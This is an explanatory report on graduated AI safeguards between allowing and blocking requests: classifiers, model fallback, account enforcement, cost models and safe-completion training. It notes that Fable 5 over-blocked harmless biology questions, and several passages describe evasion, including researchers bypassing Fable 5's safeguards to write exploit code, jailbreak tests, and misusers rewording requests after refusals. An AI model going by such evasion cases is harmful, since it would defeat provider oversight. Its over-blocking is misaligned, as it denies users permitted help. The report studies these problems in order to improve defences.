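# Graduated interventions between allowing and blocking in deployed AI safeguards

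## What lies between allowing a request and blocking it?

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use safeguards meant to prevent people from using the assistants to do harm. With the simplest safeguard, the assistant either answers a request or refuses it. By late 2026, the large providers had added many middle options, which are responses that neither serve the request in full nor simply refuse it. The assistant may give the general part of an answer and leave out the dangerous detail, or a weaker model may take over the conversation. The provider may also warn the user, slow the account down, ask for proof of identity or pass the case to a human.

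Providers use middle options because they seldom know what a user intends. It is harder to say whether these options reduce misuse.

### One request, from training to enforcement

A user might upload the source code of a mail server and ask an assistant to find a security flaw in it, then write a short program proving that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The server's maintainers have good reason to ask for this, but so does someone planning to break into it.

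The model's own training is the first safeguard to act on a request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes trained behaviour separately from the automated systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. Training need not produce a flat yes or no. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive AI guardrails, distinguishes a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, partial compliance and full compliance. In that study, partial compliance means a vague reply that looks cooperative and doesn't disclose that anything is missing. A partial answer can also be open about its limits. For the mail server, the model might name the type of flaw and explain how to patch it, but decline to provide a working attack. OpenAI trains its models to give such replies through a method it calls safe-completion, which rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. OpenAI's *Our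 commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar approach to questions about violence, which ChatGPT may discuss for historical or educational purposes while omitting operational instructions.

The next safeguards are classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag requests or answers that look risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system that covers every conversation with GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic falls under biology and chemistry or under cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the reply with a taxonomy of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk part. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numerical states inside the network as it produces text. When the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the text while a separate check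 runs, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. If the reply continues, the mail-server user might notice only a delay.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also uses steering and model switching. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes steering: when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system adds instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives alongside the user's words. On the company's Fable models, a flagged request usually triggers a fallback to a less capable Claude model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that replied. If users have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit it and retry. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a passage in uploaded code could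 trigger the switch even if the typed question looked harmless.

Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. OpenAI's threat model, for example, includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Providers therefore also review logs afterwards. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which helps it find misuse such as automated influence operations. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from the Gemini API, its interface for developers, for 55 days, and authorised employees may assess flagged content. If the mail-server user has sent the same request about forty other companies' software, the pattern would show at this stage.

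The company can then act on the account based on what the review finds. OpenAI lists several possible responses: extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for verified access (looser safeguards for users who have proved who they are and what work they do), loss of the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, and finally suspension or a ban. Google may start with an email asking about the use case, and closes accounts only as a last resort. Anthropic can disable a single tool, the one that lets Claude operate a computer, on suspect accounts. It built in this option because tests before the tool's release suggested that it could help spammers.

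The account's history also affects the first stage. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it judges to be higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the ambiguous cyber work that the standard one allows. Two people can therefore send the same mail-server request and get different replies because their account histories differ.

In a few cases, the provider alerts someone outside the service. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account when its systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance.

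Sorted by what they act on, the middle options look like this:

| Acts on | Middle options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Partial answer, added instructions, crisis information | Anthropic steers replies to suspected spammers |
| The attempt | Warning, pause, rate limit, charge | OpenAI pauses text during a second check |
| The model that serves it | Fallback, stricter setting of the same model | Anthropic passes flagged Fable requests to an Opus model |
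| The account | Extra monitoring, loss of a tool, invitation to verify, suspension | Google limits or pauses access for a time |
| People outside the service | Notice to parents, a chosen contact or police | OpenAI alerts parents in rare cases |

Most entries in the second row are forms of friction, meaning an added step, delay, price or limit that makes an action harder without forbidding it. Price is the least obvious form. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests, including biology requests, that its classifiers stop before any answer appears.

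An option in one row can succeed where an option in another fails. A partial answer withholds information, but the user can ask again. Suspending the account stops further requests from it, but its owner keeps what they have already learned.

### Dual use and the two kinds of error

The mail-server request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve honest or harmful purposes. Even a classifier that interpreted the request perfectly could not determine from the wording who was asking or why. Dual-use requests are common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

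A classifier will make two kinds of mistakes: false positives, where it treats an honest request or user as misuse, and false negatives, where it misses misuse. For a given classifier, a stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately accepting more false positives through a safety margin, a band of probably honest requests that the classifier catches so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a far wider margin for cybersecurity than any earlier Claude model, and with almost all biology blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model.

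By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. The reduction helps people with questions about their lab results, but it doesn't measure misuse. Anthropic did verify that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

An outside test of Astra shows the same tradeoff. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, listed requests it thought a model should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also let through fewer benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

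Because harmful requests are rare, safeguards that wrongly block even a few percent of honest requests can stop far more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology request in ten thousand is malicious and that SecureBio's rates held for ordinary traffic. Out of a million requests, the safeguards would stop about 83 of the 100 malicious ones and roughly 47,000 honest ones, so fewer than one stopped request in five hundred would be malicious. The real proportion may be higher, because everyday questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than SecureBio's test items. Still, if malicious requests are anything like this rare, any action a provider takes against flagged users will mostly affect honest people, which is the basic appeal of a response milder than refusal.

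### The precedent in platform moderation

Social media companies faced the question of what lies between allowing and blocking before AI developers did. *Content Moderation Remedies* (Goldman, 2021) begins with a May 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that had been slowed down to make her appear drunk. Twitter left the video up, YouTube removed it, and Facebook kept it but showed people who were about to share it a notice with links to fact-checks.

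Goldman, a law professor, argues that legislation and public debate had focused on removal and neglected responses like Facebook's. He catalogues about three dozen remedies, each of which at least one service had used. They fall into five categories: actions on a piece of content (such as a warning screen or a redaction), actions on an account, limits on visibility, financial penalties, and other remedies, such as teaching users the rules or reporting them to the police.

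Not all of this carries over to AI assistants. Most of the eleven visibility limits, the largest category, have no counterpart in a private chat, where only one person reads the reply. A platform can redact a post that a user wrote, but an AI provider's own model writes the reply, so the provider can change the content before anyone reads it.

Goldman's argument applies best to AI providers where it deals with uncertainty. A platform often cannot tell whether a post is defamatory because it lacks the facts that would settle the matter. When a platform suspects a violation but cannot prove it, Goldman suggests a less severe remedy, which reduces the harm from a mistake and leaves time for more facts to emerge. He compares this to a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court may issue before deciding a case. AI providers are in much the same position when they receive dual-use requests.

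Goldman also sees a limit to gradual punishment. The regulation scholar John Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion and moving to harsher sanctions only when milder ones fail, and many services escalate account penalties this way, from warning to ban. Goldman points out that this method requires repeated dealings with the same person, so it does not work on people who want to cause harm once and never return, or who can come back under a new identity. The attackers AI providers worry about most may well fit that description.

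Goldman's catalogue records what services do but doesn't show what works. He expects the best answers about the effect of combining remedies to come only from experiments and data.

### How to show that misuse fell

"Less misuse" can mean a reduction in at least four things. The first is unsafe answers, or how often the model produces harmful content. The second is repeated attempts, where the same user rewords a request and tries again after a safeguard has acted. The third is reoffending over a longer period, where an account breaks the rules again after a warning or suspension. The fourth is harm in the world, such as break-ins, fraud or injuries. Providers can measure unsafe answers before they release a model, but they can barely measure harm in the world because they don't see it happen and the worst kinds are rare.

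Published figures for safeguards often measure how models answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI tested the model alone, without its production safeguards, using prompts built to defeat earlier models. The results are decent evidence of safer output, but they cannot show whether a real attacker would have given up after the first refusal or tried fifty more times.

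Middle options make unsafe answers harder to count, because someone has to decide whether a partial answer gives enough help to be considered unsafe. SecureBio's 82.9% figure, for example, includes "soft" refusals, which are replies that a panel of models judged not to answer the question in substance. A weaker model's reply may also be safer but still prompt more attempts, because a dissatisfied user has a reason to rephrase.

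A randomised test gives the clearest evidence of whether an intervention changes what users do. The provider randomly assigns flagged users to receive, for example, a warning or no warning, and compares what the two groups do next. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck was caused by the warning. No responsible provider will randomly switch off its safeguards against weapons requests, however, so the method suits minor abuse or a comparison between two cautious responses. The results are also less reliable when one person runs several accounts and lands in both groups.

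A provider that cannot assign restrictions at random can sometimes estimate their effect by comparing accounts on either side of an enforcement threshold. If a system scores accounts from 0 to 100 and restricts every account at 90 or above, accounts just below and just above 90 should be nearly alike apart from the restriction. If later misuse drops sharply at 90, the restriction is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The result applies to accounts near the threshold and may not hold for an account at 99. The method also fails if users learn the threshold and stay just under it, or if another penalty starts at the same score.

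Comparing counts from before and after an intervention produces the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. Providers tend to act on accounts when behaviour is at its worst, and some of those users would have calmed down anyway. The counts also depend on how the behaviour is measured. Anthropic's 85% drop in biology fallbacks came from a redrawn classifier boundary, and would have appeared even if every user had kept asking the same questions. Goldman quotes early results with similar problems from Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network that asks users to reconsider posts that look unkind: one in five people who saw the prompt chose to edit, "resulting in 20% fewer negative comments". The 20% seems to be the one-in-five figure restated, on the assumption that every edit made the comment kinder. The quoted result also gives no comparison group to show how many people would have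 softened their words unprompted.

### Displacement

Even a well-run experiment can overstate a safeguard's effect if misuse moves to another service or tool, which is called displacement. Suppose 100 people are misusing an assistant, and 60 of them disappear from the logs after the provider adds a safeguard. The provider sees a 60% reduction, but if 45 of those 60 carry on with a competitor's model, the true reduction is 15%. New accounts cause a similar error within a single service, because a banned account shows no further misuse even if its owner continues under another name. OpenAI says it bans a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, which should reduce this error, but by an unknown amount.

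An episode from June 2026 shows how easy it can be to find a substitute. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was arguing that the bypass had exposed nothing special. The tests also don't show whether anybody switched to these alternatives.

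Even so, the finding weakens the case for the safeguard as well as the critics' case. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more honest coding work. The classifier clearly succeeds at blocking answers, but it may prevent very little harm, because a user who wanted that particular help could get it from eight other models. A safeguard is more useful for abilities that no other available model has, because a user who goes elsewhere gets a worse tool. It then achieves something even if every misuser leaves. How much it achieves depends on how far the protected model is ahead of the best alternative, and that lead shrinks as other developers catch up.

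## When does a middle option beat both allowing and blocking?

One way to answer is to compare the harm and loss each response would cause on average. Let p be the probability that a request is misuse. H is the harm added by giving a misuser a full answer, which is small if other models would have given the same help. B is the loss to an honest user who gets no answer. A middle option causes a fraction r of H and a fraction f of B. For example, if a partial answer gives misusers a fifth of the help they wanted and causes honest users three tenths of the loss a refusal would, r is 0.2 and f is 0.3.

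| Response | Cost if the request is misuse | Cost if it is honest | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | H | 0 | pH |
| Block | 0 | B | (1 − p)B |
| Middle option | rH | fB | prH + (1 − p)fB |

### The two thresholds

The middle option is cheaper than allowing when prH + (1 − p)fB is less than pH. Collecting the harm on one side gives (1 − p)fB < p(1 − r)H. Dividing through turns this into a condition on the odds of misuse:

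p/(1 − p) > fB / ((1 − r)H)

It is cheaper than blocking when prH < (1 − p)(1 − f)B, which gives an upper limit on the same odds:

p/(1 − p) < (1 − f)B / (rH)

The provider should allow the request below the lower threshold and block it above the upper one. The middle option is best between the two thresholds, but this band exists only if f/(1 − r) is smaller than (1 − f)/r, since B and H cancel. Multiplying out reduces this to r + f < 1.

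If a provider blocks a random 30% of suspicious requests and answers the rest, 70% of the harm from misuse remains and honest users bear 30% of the loss that full blocking would cause. r + f is then exactly 1, and the provider does no better than if it had chosen the less harmful of allowing and blocking. A middle option is useful only if it reduces harm from misuse by a larger percentage than it reduces the benefit to honest users. A delay that makes 40% of both groups give up fails this test, even though it would reduce misuse by 40%.

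### Why most flags are wrong

How often a request lands in the band depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose again that 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, but the classifier is now much better, catching 99% of misuse and wrongly flagging 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 that are misuse and 9,999 honest ones, so about 1% of the requests it flags are misuse.

A lower false-positive rate can still leave most flags wrong. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that flagged 0.56% of benign coding sessions. If we use 0.56% instead of 1%, about one flag in 58 is correct, though the comparison is rough because a session is longer than a request.

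Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict that a series of innocent-looking steps will end in an unethical act, and half of its 1,000 examples end in one. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, had an F1 score of 0.667 in all five subject areas. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad cases caught. A monitor that flagged every example would get the same score, but its score would fall to 0.0002 if only 1 case in 10,000 were bad.

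If H is 100 and B is 1, with r still at 0.2 and f at 0.3, a flagged request with a 1% chance of being misuse has an expected loss of 1.0 if allowed and 0.99 if blocked. The middle option has an expected loss of about 0.50, with 0.2 from remaining harm and about 0.3 from lost help.

This example favors the middle option because allowing and blocking have almost the same expected loss at a 1% chance of misuse. The middle option beats both only when the chance of misuse is between about 0.37% and 3.4%. At 10%, blocking has an expected loss of 0.90, compared with 2.27 for the middle option.

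Across all million requests, misusers do 10,000 units of harm if there is no classifier. If the provider blocks every flagged request, the total is 10,099, with 100 from the one misuser the classifier missed and 9,999 from honest users turned away. A provider that could only block would therefore do slightly better with no classifier. With the middle option, the total falls to about 5,080.

### When the harm is catastrophic

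Raising H to 1,000,000 divides both thresholds by 10,000, so the band now runs from roughly 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 286,000. The upper threshold is still about nine times the lower.

| Request | Harm (H) | Allow | Block | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, about 1% misuse | 100 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Not flagged, about 1 in a million | 100 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Flagged, about 1% misuse | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 2,000 |
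| Not flagged, about 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A flagged request is now far above the band. A middle option would beat blocking here only if it left less than about 1/14,000 of the harm, and a provider could probably never establish that it does. This is the argument for blocking catastrophic requests outright, even when almost everyone who sends them is honest.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses similar reasoning. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and choosing the best single policy for all of them. It says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could cause harm with them. On the cost model, declining at those odds is better than answering only if the harm is at least a million times the loss to an honest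 user. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The document also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, which implies that B is above zero.

In the table's last row, where H is a million, one missed misuser among the roughly 990,000 requests the classifier clears is enough to put every cleared request inside the band. The best policy by this calculation would be to apply the middle option to the whole subject. The safety margin on Fable 5 works similarly, since Anthropic sends biology requests to a weaker model even when they are very likely benign. But nobody can estimate one-in-a-million chances well enough to calculate where to draw such a line, so providers have to use judgement.

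### The reject option and learning to defer

Researchers have long studied a third response between yes and no. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues state the two-class version of Chow's rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020): if a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the system should abstain whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c.

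Chow's rule is the special case of the model above in which H and B equal 1 and r and f both equal c. The two thresholds are then c and 1 − c, and the requirement that r + f be less than 1 becomes the textbook requirement that c be less than 0.5. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also show that a system can follow the rule without computing the exact probability, as long as it can determine which side of each threshold the case falls on. That should help providers, who could train two classifiers with different error penalties instead of one that estimates p precisely.

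*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the available features don't settle the answer, and more training data may not help. Dual-use requests fit this description because the missing feature is the user's intent. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, possibly because someone designed it to fool the system. A provider might sensibly treat the two cases differently, because a strange request may itself suggest that someone is trying to get around the safeguard.

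Their survey notes that researchers typically assume a constant cost of rejection, though it may vary in reality. It surely varies for AI safeguards, because a request for proof of identity is less of a burden for a hospital pharmacist than for someone who has no institution to vouch for them.

Medicine has a closer parallel to options that gather information. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer split the decision to treat into two thresholds. A doctor rules the disease out below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between. An identity check works like that test if the provider then serves those who pass and blocks those who fail. In that case, r is the share of misusers who pass and f is the share of honest users who fail or give up. The condition r + f < 1 then means only that the check must do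 better than chance, before counting the cost of running it.

Chow's rule doesn't account for what happens to a case after the system abstains. Work on learning to defer also considers the next decision-maker, usually a human expert. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) trained models that adapted to that person's strengths and weaknesses, and found that this made the combined system more accurate than plain rejection did. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides who should handle each case, using only samples of the expert's decisions.

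So the hardest cases for a safeguard's classifier are not always the best ones to send to reviewers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should spend their time where the output is likely to be wrong, an intervention can help, and the stakes justify the review. But when reviewers could check 20% of the outputs on the paper's benchmark, ranking outputs this way limited exposure to wrong answers about as well as ranking them by risk alone. It did better on a second measure, though that result depended on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers could act on.

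The cost of review also matters. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error. At that cost, review is worthwhile only when the model's answer is more likely wrong than right. In a two-way decision, a system that could detect this could reverse its answer instead, which is why the theory limits the ratio to 0.5. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that must learn when to pass cases to experts with backlogs, using feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases it passed on. Similarly, an AI provider that reviews only flagged accounts learns little about the misuse its classifiers never flag.

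### Graded risk scores in current safeguards

To use the two thresholds, a provider needs something close to a probability of misuse. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that existing guard models (classifiers based on language models) generate a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" and don't directly output the probability of each class. A developer can derive a number from the model's internal scores for the two words, but it is useful here only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 1% of the requests scored at 1% are misuse.

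More recent systems have more than two levels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a "controversial" label for content whose safety depends on context or policy. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give a score from 0 to 100, and a platform can set its threshold at 20, 40 or 60 depending on how strict it wants to be. They also tested older guard models under strict, moderate and loose rules, tuning each model's threshold for each set of rules. Qwen3Guard's F1 on user prompts still fell by 19.2% between the strict and loose rules, which suggests that a model's confidence that something breaks a rule is a poor guide to how bad it is.

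FlexGuard's score measures the severity of the content, which is closer to H than to p. A vaccine maker's question about growing a pathogen may be very severe and almost certainly honest, and a single score can't capture both. Severity is also hard to judge. When Ding and colleagues built their test set, a language model's proposed labels matched those of human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses.

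*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the cost model because it also grades what would be lost by refusing. It rates each request on five parameters, including offensive risk and defensive benefit, and feeds the ratings into a decision tree. Its most restrictive example policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The framework still has only two outcomes, answering or refusing.

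Some guards for AI agents have a middle response. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each action an agent proposes and then execute it, ask the user or refuse. An adjustable threshold sets how readily the guard asks but does not affect refusals. The best general-purpose models they tested reached only 70–73% accuracy on this three-way choice, and many others erred heavily to one side. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rarely asked unnecessarily but let through more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

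Asking the user for confirmation protects against an agent's mistakes and a user's careless instructions. It does very little against a user who wants the harm, because that user will say yes. For deliberate misuse, r is therefore close to 1, and asking fails the r + f test as soon as it noticeably inconveniences honest users.

Grading also affects how several safeguards combine. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a system for groups of AI agents, can allow an action, give the agent feedback, ask the user to confirm, or block. When its guardrails disagree, it takes the most restrictive verdict, so a false alarm from one guardrail is enough to restrict a harmless action. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, is meant to avoid this. Its estimates imply that seven layers of defence, each able to block independently, would wrongly refuse 7.8% of queries. In the proposed design, one layer's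 alarm only raises a running risk score, which should bring wrongful refusals below 3%. Both figures are estimates based partly on published literature, and results on real traffic may differ.

*SIRF* (2026) describes a deployed three-band system for content risk control on an online platform. A second model rechecks users whom a simpler model has flagged. It automatically escalates clear violators (about 10% of flags), releases users who are clearly fine and leaves everyone else under the existing restriction. The good users it released were equivalent to 20% of the first model's false positives. The sorting therefore helped honest users, but the paper does not report whether it reduced later abuse.

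### Where the numbers come from

Providers seldom measure r or f. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) comes closest to measuring r. It used a reasoning model to grade unsafe answers on a four-level scale combining severity with the likelihood of real harm. After safe-completion training, fewer of the unsafe answers to malicious prompts were in the highest category, and more were in the "low" one. That suggests r fell, but the grader had only the text of the answers, not evidence of how people used them. The share of harm that remains may also depend on who receives the answer. An expert can fill a gap that would stop a novice, so if experts do most of the damage, an average over all misusers will underestimate r.

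*Let Them Down Easy!* found in a study of 480 participants that partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal. This does not establish that f is below 0.5, because the participants were judging prepared replies to requests that the researchers had written, and had no real need for the answers. The partial replies also hid their gaps, so a real user could feel satisfied without getting what they needed.

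Even a good estimate of r can go out of date, because misusers adapt. In the example with H at 100, the middle option beats blocking until r reaches about 0.69. That leaves a lot of room for error, but repeated attempts can use it up quickly. Suppose r is 0.2 because one misuser in five gets everything they wanted from a single try. If each further try is an independent chance, 67% have succeeded after five tries and 74% after six, which takes r past 0.69. Repeated attempts can also get past blocking, so the comparison is not quite as bad for the middle option as these figures suggest.

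Tests with fixed attacks miss this effect. The cyber monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* did well on recorded attacks. Attackers had succeeded at 77 of 88 harmful behaviours, and the monitor missed at least one successful attack for only 16 of them. But the attackers had received no feedback from the monitor, so they couldn't work around it. Real users get feedback whenever a safeguard visibly acts. Anthropic recounts that the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 came to light within three days of the model's launch.

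The model also adds up losses to different people, which not everyone accepts. With H at 100, one serious harm counts the same as turning away 100 honest users. On some moral views, many small losses, each to a different person, can never outweigh a grave harm to one, so a provider should block at much lower odds whenever lives are at stake. Anthropic's constitution gives weight to other considerations, such as whether the person at risk consented and whether the AI caused the harm directly or only helped someone else cause it. Changing H can account for some of this, though responsibility is awkward to express as a quantity of harm.

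An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed among users. An f of 0.3 could mean that every honest user loses a little, or that three in ten lose everything. Virologists and security researchers will probably trigger the classifiers repeatedly, while most other users never do. The option with the lowest total loss may still be unfair to these researchers, unless the provider gives them a way to show who they are.

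## Do partial answers withhold what matters?

A partial answer prevents harm only if it leaves out something the user needs and can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI has good evidence that training can make a model leave out more of the dangerous detail, but there is almost no evidence on whether these omissions stop anyone from causing harm.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge from the prompt what the user seemed to want, then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues, who developed the alternative, illustrate the weakness of this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, as firework crews do. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the more technical prompt in full and refused the blunter one outright,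 although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

Under safe-completion training, OpenAI grades the reply instead of the apparent intent. In the first stage, the model learns from worked examples. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written policy. OpenAI attaches the policy to the prompt, has a reasoning model consult it, and records that model's reasoning and answer. A second model discards any example whose answer breaks the policy. The new model then trains on the original prompt without the policy attached, so it has to learn to apply the rules unaided. The examples teach it to choose among three modes:

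- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't rule it out
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a short reason and constructive alternatives, when even part of the answer would be unsafe

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies like the ones that scored well. Two other models do the scoring. One gives a safety score s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for a reply that fully follows the policy. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider goals with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

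reward = h × s

(Yuan and colleagues write the reward as r. It has no connection with r in the cost model, the share of harm that remains.)

With some invented scores for the mail-server request, the effect looks like this:

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Names the flaw and explains the patch | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
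| The same, with some detail of the attack | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Complete working attack | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores ranks the careful partial answer highest because the flat refusal has almost no helpfulness and the working attack has no safety. Averaging the two scores would give the working attack 0.50, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 0.55.

Because the reward is the product of h and s, an extra detail still raises it whenever the detail increases h by a larger factor than it reduces s. If the safety model wrongly scored the working attack as a mild violation, at 0.75, the attack would earn a reward of 0.75 and beat the careful answer. When the best safe reply is a refusal with alternatives, which earns 0.40, a full answer needs a safety score only just over 0.40 to beat it. The method therefore depends on a safety model that can identify which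 details matter, and it tolerates the least scoring error on requests where the assistant can safely offer little.

OpenAI also changed its definition of an unsafe reply. Under its old policy on illicit wrongdoing, the model was meant to refuse any prompt that sought instructions or too closely resembled a request for them. Under the new policy, a reply is unsafe if it would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting and disclosure of sensitive data can all count. The model may now, for example, describe commonly known car theft methods in broad terms. It should still refuse if the user states a harmful purpose, even when the policy would otherwise allow the information.

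Whether a reply lowers a barrier depends on what the user already knows and can find out, and a model that scores text can only estimate both. When GPT-5, the first model with safe-completion training, received the technical firework prompt, it withheld the numbers. It directed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit model with symbols instead of values. A licensed crew can get the missing values from its supplier and loses very little. For someone with no supplier, the missing values might end the project or add half an hour of searching, and no one can tell which from the text of the reply.

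### Safer answers on OpenAI's tests

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then graded the replies and classified each prompt's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious.

They compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two versions of a model similar to o4-mini (one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models) that differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The production comparison is more realistic, but those two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so it is weaker evidence of what caused any difference.

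| Result | Controlled pair (refusal training, then safe-completion) | Production pair (o3, then GPT-5 Thinking) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Improved | Up 9 percentage points |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | Up 10 percentage points |
| Replies that human reviewers rated safe | 87%, then 90% | 85%, then 90% |
| How often reviewers found each model more helpful | 30%, then 53% | 32%, then 56% |
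| Replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe | Down by a third | Down by half |

The dual-use result from the controlled pair is the most persuasive, because the two models differed only in their safety training and a choice between allowing and blocking works worst on dual-use prompts. The production pair's gains of nine and ten points are probably due in part to GPT-5 being a stronger model.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Much of this gain follows from how the scale works, since it gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal that adds safety information 2. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over replies that the grader had judged safe. The gain mostly reflects cautions, alternatives and general information in place of bare refusals.

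The safe-completion version of the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one in one category, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues report this in a footnote and suggest that the extra failures were probably less severe. Given the reward, a small regression is to be expected here, though they didn't test that explanation. A bare refusal can't reveal anything harmful, while a model that tries to say something useful to a person with a stated harmful purpose has more chances to do so. Safeguards against misuse also matter most on these prompts.

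In biology, the researchers used 620 prompts for which a fully detailed reply could be dangerous, mixed with some that only looked risky. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on both safety and helpfulness. Its unsafe answers were also milder, with 14.7% carrying a high or moderate risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

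The share of unsafe answers that are serious can fall simply because a model makes more trivial mistakes. Yuan and colleagues therefore also charted severity across all answers to the main set of prompts, including the safe ones, and still found a shift towards milder harm.

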